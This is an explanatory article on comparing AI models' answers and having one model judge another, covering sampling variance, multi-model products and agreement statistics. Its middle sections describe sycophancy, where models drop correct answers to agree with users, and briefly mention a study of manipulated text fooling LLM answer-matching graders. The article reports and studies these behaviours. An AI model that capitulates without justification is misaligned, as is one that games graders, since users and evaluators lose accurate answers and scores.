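# Comparing the answers of different AI models and asking one model to explain another's

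## What happens when one model is asked about another model's answer?

Many people use more than one large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. When an answer matters or looks odd, they put the same question to a second model. If the second answer differs, they often paste one model's reply into the other and ask for a comment. *The Star Chamber*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes how programmers do this. They ask Claude, doubt the answer, try ChatGPT, paste the result into Gemini for a contrary view, and then weigh the answers in their heads. According to the post, they tend to become less careful after a few rounds of copying between tabs.

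Cross-model adjudication means using one model, the adjudicator, to explain, criticise or decide between answers when at least one of them came from another model. The value of its verdict depends partly on how models arrive at answers.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

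$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature piles nearly all the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

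Because of that draw, the same model can answer the same question differently twice. Suppose a reply reaches a point where the next word must be "walk" or "drive", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model will then pick "drive" in three replies out of ten, and the rest of each reply will fit the word it picked. Two runs of the same model will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Many recent models write out some working before they answer, and they produce that working by the same random draws, so two runs can diverge long before either reaches a conclusion. Even at the lowest temperature, small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change the result when two options are almost equally likely.

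One model can give different answers to the same question, as a car wash question that circulated widely in early 2026 shows. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six different prompts, 20 times each. The model was wrong every time with no extra instructions, right in 30% of runs when the prompt included details of the user's car, location and parking, and right in 85% when the prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result in order. Under each of the last two prompts, then, the model gave both answers. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same step-by-step instruction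 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on its own. Inside a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, it gave 6 out of 20 in one version and none in another.

Some questions get more consistent answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a verdict on 240 short moral stories, collecting 21 answers per story from each model. On most stories, all 21 of a model's answers agreed. They calculate that even 21 identical answers are compatible with up to a 13% chance that the next answer will be the opposite. A user who gets the same answer twice has therefore learned little about how settled it is.

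Models from different companies have further reasons to differ. Each company trains on its own collection of text, with its own gaps and cut-off date. In a later stage of training, called tuning, companies adjust the model towards replies that human raters or automated graders score highly, and they reward different qualities. Products also differ in reasoning effort, meaning how much working the model writes before it answers, and in whether the model can search the web. So someone who compares two chat apps is usually comparing their settings as well as their models.

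Models from the same company can also disagree. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven publicly downloadable models on six phrasings of the car-wash question. Six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, preferred walking, the wrong answer, on every phrasing. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six.

Models differ widely on a larger set of questions. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that each hide an impossibility under numbers and logistics, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap most often, in 54.8% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.7 least often, in 8.8%. The two models' results must therefore have differed on at least 46% of the questions. The researchers selected questions that made a model fail, so the scores don't show how often models make mistakes in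 everyday use.

### One exchange and its four outcomes

A user asks two models, A and B, the car-wash question. A answers "walk" and B answers "drive". The user then pastes A's reply into the conversation with B and asks why the other model said that. B can keep its answer or make a concession, which is a statement that the other answer is right and its own was wrong. The same two responses are possible if A had answered "drive" and B "walk", so there are four possible outcomes.

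| | B keeps its answer | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| A answered "walk", B answered "drive" | B rightly holds | B wrongly concedes |
| A answered "drive", B answered "walk" | B wrongly holds | B rightly concedes |

Anyone who knows that the car must come along can read off the cell. Someone who did not know would see much the same text in both cells of a column. A wrong concession might grant that the other model has a point, because such a short trip wastes fuel and wears a cold engine. A right concession might grant that the other model has a point, because a car left at home stays dirty. Each offers an admission and then a sensible-sounding reason, and the user who needed to ask has no answer key to hold them against. Signs of care do not help much. Among the wrong replies that Wu and colleagues reproduce is one that calls the question "trickier than it sounds" before recommending a walk,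 with numbered reasons. (When a question has more than two possible answers things get worse, since A and B can both be wrong and a concession may only trade one error for another.)

Whether a concession is correct is also separate from whether it is justified. Capitulation is a concession that the evidence shown to the model does not justify. If A's pasted reply is the bare word "drive" and B switches at once, B has capitulated, even though "drive" is correct. Huang and Zhang point out that counting how often models change their answers under challenge does not distinguish corrections from capitulations. They could separate the two only on arithmetic problems, where the right answer was known. On those problems, one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any work. The challenges in their experiments were scripted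 lines from a user, and nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, so the result applies to pasted answers only by analogy.

A frequent explanation for unjustified concessions is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe or want, at the cost of accuracy. Tuning on human ratings is a plausible cause, because raters may like replies that agree with them. Some researchers test for sycophancy by stating the user's opinion and checking whether the model's answer moves towards it. Others let the model answer first and then dispute the answer. Pasting in a rival answer partly resembles both tests, because even though the user has not said that A is right, B's input now contains a competing answer and a hint that someone is dissatisfied with the first one.

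A model can also change its answer for reasons other than sycophancy. A second opinion is some evidence, and moving towards a better-informed source is reasonable. The source label, meaning the words in the prompt that identify who produced an answer, can also have an effect by itself. In *Who Flips?* (2026), all seven models changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed a counterargument to the model's own earlier session than when the same argument came with no source. B's answer can also change by chance, because its second reply is a new random sample. Huang and Zhang therefore repeated every test without the challenge and subtracted the changes of answer that still occurred.

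### Four requests that sound like one

The question "Why did the other model say 'walk'?" could be a request for any of four tasks, and a good reply to one may be useless as a reply to another.

Taken literally, the request is for B to explain how A reached its answer. The facts depend on A's training, its working, any hidden instructions from its maker, any web pages it retrieved, and chance. B has only the pasted words. *The Model Says Walk* reports experiments that masked, neutralised or contradicted the distance in the car-wash question. Every model moved towards driving, whereas changes to the stated goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. This is decent evidence that the short distance pulls all seven models towards walking, and that in six of them the pull is strong enough to produce the wrong answer. Getting that evidence required running the models repeatedly on altered questions.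 If B writes that A probably fixed on the short distance, that is an educated guess, though it may well be right.

A user might instead ask B for the best case for walking. B can mention saving fuel, not having to park and getting a little exercise, whether or not walking is the right choice. This is a rationalisation, an argument written to reach a given conclusion, and it need not reflect how A or anyone else reached that conclusion. Even a persuasive argument is weak evidence for its conclusion when the model was asked to argue for it.

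Whether X is right is a question about car washes, and the answer doesn't depend on A. B can answer yes, no or "cannot tell", and on many problems it can check by redoing a calculation or looking up a source. Even a model that failed the original question may do well here. Wu and colleagues found that models can recognise a trap without acting on it. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 went along with the impossible task in 86.2% of the cases in which its reply had recognised the problem. When they asked models that had failed in this way about the hidden obstacle without the misleading task, the models could often produce the relevant common sense. So B may rightly concede because the second question is easier than the first, not out of deference.

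Choosing between X and Y is an even narrower task. "Neither" isn't an option unless the user adds it. In the example, B also wrote one of them, so it is judging its own work and may favour it. Models that act as judges have other biases too, some of which favour style over substance.

The most likely confusion is that a user asks for the first of these jobs, gets the second, and mistakes it for the third. For example, B gives a fluent account of why someone might walk to a car wash, and the user concludes that B endorses walking.

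### Products built on the comparison

Software can now paste the answers from one model to another. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, put a small program that does this, called LLM Council, on GitHub. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reprints his description of it, and VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing* describes the steps. The program sends the user's question to four models at once, by default GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model then receives the others' answers with the names removed and ranks them for accuracy and insight. Finally, a "chairman" model, by default Gemini 3, receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes a single reply. Of the four requests, this is choosing between answers.

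Karpathy reported that the models were often "surprisingly willing" to rank another model's answer above their own. He was using the program to read book chapters, where there is no answer key, so his report doesn't establish whether those rankings were sound. According to VentureBeat, the models consistently ranked GPT-5.1 first and Claude last, but Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's answers.

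Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan. The user picks three models, and another model, the synthesiser, compiles their answers into a table. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the table lists where the models agree, where they differ and what only one of them mentioned, and the user can still read the full answers. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* reports that the synthesiser also resolves conflicts where it can and writes one combined answer. When it resolves a conflict, the user gets one model's judgement and has to open the separate answers to see what that model rejected. Perplexity's launch post promised a "more accurate, higher-confidence answer". LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026) cautioned that a result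 on which several models agree can look more reliable than it is.

Microsoft followed in March 2026 with two modes for Researcher, the report-writing agent in its Copilot assistant. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, posted by a Microsoft employee under the name gauravanand (2026), describes both. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where they agree and diverge. Both full reports remain available, according to Microsoft's help page. In Critique, one model writes a draft and a second reviews and improves it, which is closer to asking whether X is right. On a set of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7.0 points above the best system in the paper that introduced the test. Compared with Researcher running on a single model, it improved more in breadth and presentation than in factual accuracy. These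 are Microsoft's own figures, and a language model, GPT-5.2, did the grading.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, released a version for programmers in June 2026. OpenRouter's *Fusion* sends a prompt to a panel of models with web search on. A judge model then lists points of agreement, contradictions and blind spots, and writes the final answer from that list.

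GitHub's command-line coding assistant includes a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which deliberately uses a different company's model from the one that did the work. GitHub's stated reason is that a model checking its own work still has the same training data and blind spots. At first, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. Since May 2026, GitHub (2026) has also offered a Claude reviewer for sessions that a GPT model leads.

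Code has an advantage over most pasted answers because it can be run. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult real-world coding problems, GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. That figure measures the quality of the finished code, not how often the reviewer was right or how often Sonnet gave up a sound plan because the reviewer objected.

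## How are consistency and correctness measured across models?

GitHub could measure its reviewer's performance because code either passes its tests or fails them. For most other questions, researchers write an answer key beforehand and check each model's answers against it. A model whose answers match the key on $c$ out of $N$ questions has an accuracy of $c/N$.

Consistency means that answers match one another, so measuring it doesn't require an answer key. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Jo's runs without extra instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to the car-wash question every time.

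### Consistency within one model

Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples from one model that give its most common answer. If a model answers a question $n$ times and gives answer $a$ in $n_a$ of them, then

$$\text{self-consistency} = \frac{\max_a n_a}{n}$$

and the figure for a whole test is the average over its questions. A model that says "walk" in seven runs out of ten scores 70%. The chance that two of its runs agree is a different number, about 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), although people call both of them "consistency". The number of samples matters too. A model that in effect tosses a coin between two answers will average 75% when researchers take three samples per question, and 59% when they take 21. Figures from tests with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable.

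To measure stability under rewording, researchers put each question in several phrasings and count the questions on which the model gives the same answer in all of them. A stricter version counts only the questions that the model gets right in every phrasing. The two scores can differ widely. Six of the seven models in *The Model Says Walk* preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question, so they would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. The rewording must also not change the correct answer. Adding "I left the car there yesterday", for example, would make walking correct. Answers also vary when the same phrasing is repeated, so researchers have to compare that variation with the variation between phrasings.

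Stability over time is harder to interpret. If a model answers differently in September than in July, the cause may be the random draw, a new version of the model, different search results or a change in the facts. When the facts have changed, the model that sticks to its old answer is the one in error, so a key for such questions needs dates. (The answer flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after an argument for a wrong one, also measures stability, but under pressure.)

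### A hundred questions and two models

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions once. Every question has four options, one of them correct. The results are as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| A wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two models choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 13 questions that both get wrong.

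Model A's accuracy is 80% and model B's is 75%. The agreement rate is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Of the 100 questions here, both models answer 68 correctly and give the same wrong answer to 9, so their agreement rate is 77%. Someone without an answer key could calculate this rate but could not tell which of the 77 shared answers were wrong.

The same-wrong-answer rate is the share of identical choices among the questions that both models get wrong. Here it is 9 out of 13, or 69%. If each model picked independently and at random among the three wrong options, they would match on about 4 of the 13 questions, and on nine or more in fewer than one test in a hundred. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting, since question-writers often include one because people fall for it. Two models that have nothing else in common can therefore make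 the same mistake because of the question.

### Correcting for chance

Accurate models often agree just because they are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models whose errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions, but if each is right half the time, both will be right on only 25%. So an agreement rate of 77% is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect from the models' accuracies alone.

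The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960 and which researchers also use to check whether two human annotators sort items in the same way:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means complete agreement.

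One way to use the formula is on correctness. Each answer is marked simply right or wrong, and two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues proposed this version in 2020, under the name error consistency, for comparing image classifiers with people. The expected agreement is then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \text{acc}_A \cdot \text{acc}_B + (1-\text{acc}_A)(1-\text{acc}_B)$$

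In the example, both models are right on 68 questions and both wrong on 13, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.81. The expected figure is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.35, or about 0.46. The highest kappa this pair could reach is 0.86 rather than 1, because models with accuracies of 80% and 75% must differ in correctness on at least 5 questions.

Kappa on correctness is a flawed measure of whether models give the same answers, because it counts the 4 questions on which A and B chose different wrong options as agreement. Applying kappa to the chosen letters would not solve this. Cohen's formula calculates expected agreement from how often each rater uses each category, but the letters on a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning, so shuffling the options would change the result.

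Goel and colleagues designed a measure for this case, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa but defines both quantities differently. The observed agreement uses the probabilities that the two models assign to each option:

$$c_{\text{obs}}^{p} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_A(o)\, p_B(o)$$

$D$ is the set of questions and $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$. The inner sum is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For the expected agreement, let $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Then

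$$c_{\text{exp}}^{p} = \bar{p}_A \bar{p}_B + (1-\bar{p}_A)(1-\bar{p}_B)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

The expected agreement is the chance that both models are right plus the chance that both happen to pick the same wrong option, assuming each spreads its errors evenly across the wrong options. CAPA uses the formula for kappa, but replaces kappa's observed and expected agreement with its own versions.

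Chat apps do not normally show these probabilities. When they are unavailable, Goel and colleagues assign probability 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the rest. In the example, $c_{\text{obs}}^{p}$ then equals the agreement rate of 0.77. With four options, the expected agreement is 0.60 + 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.617, and CAPA is 0.40. This is lower than the kappa of 0.46 mainly because the 4 differing errors now count as disagreements. On questions with only two options, there is only one way to be wrong, so the two measures are equal.

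Comparing only top answers can mislead, so the probabilities matter where they are available. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The models are almost the same, but a comparison of top answers finds no agreement. A model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer as one that gives 0.51 and 0.49, but only the first has a real preference. The observed agreement in CAPA is about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second. Someone without access to the probabilities can estimate them roughly by asking each question many times and counting the answers.

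Two models can have a positive kappa or CAPA without sharing training data or reasoning alike, because the baseline assumes that every question is equally hard. For example, if each model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on the easy half of a test and a 55% chance on the hard half, kappa on correctness will be about 0.21 even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, because both do worse on the hard half.

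### Whether A is really better than B

A scored five points higher than B, but on 81 of the 100 questions both were right or both were wrong. Those questions cannot favour either model. McNemar's test uses only the rest, the 12 that A alone got right and the 7 that B alone got right. If the models were equally good, each of these 19 questions would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test asks how often 19 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 7, in either direction:

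$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{19}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{19} = \frac{2 \times 94{,}184}{524{,}288} \approx 0.36$$

Two equally good models would produce a gap this large in about 36% of such tests, so the five-point difference may well be due to chance. Researchers conventionally look for a probability below 5%. With 19 differing questions, that requires a split of at least 15 to 4, since 14 to 5 gives 6%.

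The models may still differ. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from A trailing by 3.5 points to A leading by 13.5, and a gap at either end would matter to someone choosing between them. More questions would narrow the interval. With 400 questions in the same proportions, the split would be 48 to 28 and the p-value about 0.03.

### Matching answers in free text

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. A reply to the car-wash question might run to three paragraphs and end with "you'll need the car there anyway". To score it, a person or program has to decide whether that means the same as "drive".

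A program can check answers when their form is strict enough. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tests how well models replace listed words in a text. A program computes the correct text and compares the model's version with it position by position, using the lines to align them. Models often add a friendly phrase before or after the text, which could make a flawless answer score as completely wrong. The program therefore drops such added lines if the number of remaining lines is correct.

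For free-form answers, researchers increasingly use a second model to judge whether a reply means the same thing as the reference answer. This model usually sees the question too. The prompt in *TALES* (2025), a study of how models portray cultures in stories, is typical. It tells GPT-4o to print only "True" or "False", to accept synonyms and other languages, and to mark a reply false if it contradicts the reference or changes its meaning. The study used a model because a plain text comparison would have rejected correct answers over small differences in spelling.

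Checking whether an answer matches a reference is usually easier for a model than judging it without one, because the model doesn't have to know the correct answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared several methods on answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics. Multiple choice gave the model a much higher accuracy than any other method. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to judge the answers without a reference came closer to the true results, and matching against a reference came much closer still. Matching suits mathematics because a problem usually has one answer that can take only a few forms. When many different answers are correct, comparing a reply with a single reference can be harder than checking it directly. The paper gives the example of a problem whose solution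 is a network of points and lines, where deciding whether two networks are the same can take more work than testing whether one of them solves the problem.

A matcher makes two kinds of mistake. It can reject correct answers, at some rate $f_r$, and accept wrong ones, at some rate $f_a$. A model with true accuracy $t$ will then show a measured accuracy of

$$m = t(1-f_r) + (1-t)f_a$$

If the matcher rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, A's 80% becomes 78% and B's 75% becomes about 74%, so A still leads by slightly less. But the error rates may depend on how a model writes. If the matcher rejects 10% of A's correct answers because their conclusions are hedged and hard to find, but only 2% of B's, then A measures 74% and B 76%. B now scores higher even though it is less accurate, and the scores alone would not show why. The only protection is to have people check a sample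 of each model's answers, including some that the matcher accepted.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested whether manipulated text could mislead four matchers. Two of them, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, had also written answers for the test, so the researchers could check whether a model favoured its own text. Qwen3-4B kept writing explanations when the prompt asked only for a score, and a tight length limit cut off its reply before the score appeared. The researchers had to raise the limit and search the output for its last number.

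The same difficulty arises when researchers compare two models' answers to calculate an agreement rate. Two answers that contradict each other can also both be compatible with a third, as "1994" and "1996" are with "the nineties". The agreement rate can change a good deal depending on how strictly researchers define "the same answer", so they have to settle on a definition before they see the results.

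### Equal settings and repeated samples

A comparison between models is reliable only to the extent that their settings match. In Jo's follow-up, the instruction that always worked on its own mostly failed inside a longer prompt. A tester who gave the short prompt to one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the long prompt to another would have found a large difference between two identical models. Anyone who compares chat apps runs this risk, because each company adds its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see.

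Worked examples in a prompt also change the result, sometimes for the worse. The UK's Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about public services and found that adding examples made their answers shorter and less accurate. It also found very high variance in every model.

Web search has to be on for both models or off for both, because otherwise a question about current events mostly tests which one could look things up. The models should also answer on the same day. Reasoning effort is harder to match, since one company's "high" setting may not involve the same amount of reasoning as another's. Some testers equalise cost or time, which is closer to comparing the models. Others test each product as its users would find it, which is closer to comparing the products. Testers should report which approach they used alongside the score.

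Even with equal settings, replies are still drawn at random, so one reply from each model may differ even if both models have the same chance of giving each answer. To show that two models differ, a tester needs repeated samples from both, and the models must disagree with each other more often than each disagrees with itself.

Repeated samples have a limit, too. With $N$ questions and $n$ samples of each, the uncertainty in a model's accuracy (its standard error) is

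$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much its results vary when it answers the same question again. If A had an 80% chance on every one of the 100 questions, five samples of each would cut the standard error from 4 points to 1.8. If A always got the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong, extra samples would change nothing. The remaining uncertainty would come from the choice of questions, and only more questions could reduce it.

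### When the answer key is wrong

All the measures except self-consistency, stability and the agreement rate depend on the key, and even careful keys contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had checked the flags. After the human review, the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

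According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, together 42%. The changes affected the wording of problems as well as how Epoch checks the answers, so the 42% is not the share of listed answers that were wrong. Because of the changes, scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

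The 100-question example shows how that can happen. Suppose the key was wrong and the models were right on 4 of the 9 questions where A and B share a "wrong" answer. Correcting the key raises A's accuracy from 80% to 84% and B's from 75% to 79%. The agreement rate stays at 77% because it doesn't depend on the key, and McNemar's test still compares 12 with 7. But kappa on correctness falls from 0.46 to 0.37 and CAPA from 0.40 to 0.29, because the errors in the key had made the models look more alike in their mistakes than they were.

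Errors in the key on other questions can distort the gap between the models. If the key is wrong on just 2 of the 12 questions that only A seemed to get right, and B answered both correctly, A drops to 78% and B rises to 77%, leaving A one point ahead. The first questions worth rechecking by hand are therefore those on which two good models share an answer that the key rejects, and those that decide the gap between them.

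### Full Fact's daily questions

Many everyday questions have no answer key, and their answers change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first results of a benchmark for such questions in October 2026. Its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, according to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the results, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives mid-July as the start of the test.

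Full Fact wrote its own benchmark answers, and people rather than a model annotated the replies. They scored them on five criteria:

- factuality, meaning accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly;
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limits;
- timeliness, meaning current information and some awareness of when it may be stale;
- consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes;
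- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

Human scoring on this scale takes a lot of work but is not unusual. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union project, journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed how four assistants answered questions about the news. Human annotators can recognise when an answer is technically true but misleading, which a program that compares answers with a one-line reference would probably miss. But annotators can also disagree with each other, particularly about qualities like balance.

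Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the central misinformation around the more sensitive topics. Answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, the chatbots gave outdated information or presented rules for one part of the UK as applying everywhere.

The examples TRT Haber relays are more informative than the overall verdict. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. When asked for the year, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots quoted a weekly asylum payment of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

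Anyone who checked only whether the reasoning was plausible would have missed another error. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact's checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

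Daily testing catches changes that a single test would miss, but it can't by itself explain them. If an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the cause might be a different web page in the search results, an unannounced update to the model or random variation in its output. Asking each question several times on the same day would help to separate these causes, since a change in the world wouldn't explain why a chatbot gives both 2022 and 2025 as answers within an hour.

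## What do agreement and disagreement between models say about who is right?

In the 100-question example, models A and B gave the same answer to 77 questions, and 68 of those answers (88%) were right. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 97%.

The 97% follows from the accuracies alone. With unrelated errors, A and B are both right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of questions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. If each also spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, they pick the same one on a third of that 5%. The chance that an agreed answer is right is then

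$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.05/3} \approx 0.973$$

Neither assumption holds in the example. The models are both wrong on 13 questions instead of 5, and they pick the same wrong option on 9 of the 13, where an even spread would give about 4. If their wrong answers on those 13 questions were evenly spread, the answers they agree on would still be right 94% of the time. Because they often pick the same wrong option, the figure is 88%.

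A's answer alone is right 80 times in 100, which is odds of 4 to 1. B's agreement multiplies those odds by the chance that B agrees when A is right, divided by the chance that B agrees when A is wrong. If the models' errors were unrelated, the multiplier would be 0.75 ÷ (0.25/3) = 9, and the odds would rise to 36 to 1. In the example, the multiplier is (68/80) ÷ (9/20), or about 1.9, so the odds rise only to 7.6 to 1. Almost all of the difference comes from how often B repeats A's mistakes, which a user can't observe without an answer key.

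### When the two models differ

A and B gave different answers to 23 questions. A was right on 12 of them, B on 7 and neither on 4. A user who knew that A was the better model and always sided with it would be right on 52% of the disagreements. A flawless adjudicator would raise the total score from 80 to 87. Choosing between the two answers could not raise it further, because both models were wrong on 4 of the disagreements and gave the same wrong answer to 9 other questions.

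Disagreement is more useful for deciding which answers to check. A was wrong on 11 of the 23 questions where B differed (48%) and on 9 of the 77 where B agreed (12%). Looking up the answers to the 23 questions where they differed would uncover 11 of A's 20 mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

The numbers in the example are invented, but real models share errors at similar rates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The one from Stanford's Helm has 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, has 349 models and 12,032 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

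On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate. Some pairs made nearly identical errors. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models.

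Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models were also more likely to make the same errors, even after controlling for company. According to the regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points on the Helm data, but nearly 7 on the Hugging Face data.

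Kim and colleagues do not establish why more accurate models make more similar errors. One plausible explanation does not require shared training. Suppose two weak models miss the same 100 questions. On 80 of them, each model picks at random among three wrong options, and on the other 20, both choose the same plausible but wrong option. They will give the same wrong answer on about 47 of the 100. If two stronger models answer the 80 correctly but still make the same mistakes on the other 20, they will match on all their errors. The researchers mention a version of this explanation, in which some wrong answers are closer to the right one and better models may choose them more often.

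Errors in the answer key can also make models look more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for small models that estimated quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so errors in the key were a minor cause in that dataset. Similar training text may be another cause, but this is hard to test because companies seldom publish what they train on.

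Kim and colleagues also scored models by using another model's answers as the key. In the 100-question example, using A's answers as the key would give B 77%, the rate at which the two agree, instead of 75%. Using B's answers would give A 77% instead of 80%. In the Helm data too, using a model's answers as the key made weaker models look better than they were, especially those from the same company, and made stronger ones look worse.

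### What predicts shared failure

A user who wants a second opinion would like to know in advance which models fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, and then measured how far each of the 703 possible pairs of models differed by compressing their replies. Compression software saves space by reusing patterns. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of reply $x$ and $C(xy)$ that of the two replies joined together, their distance is

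$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

The distance is small when the second reply contains little that is not in the first. It also depends on which characters the two replies use, regardless of order, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the replies' bytes shuffled and removed the part of the distance predictable from the shuffled text.

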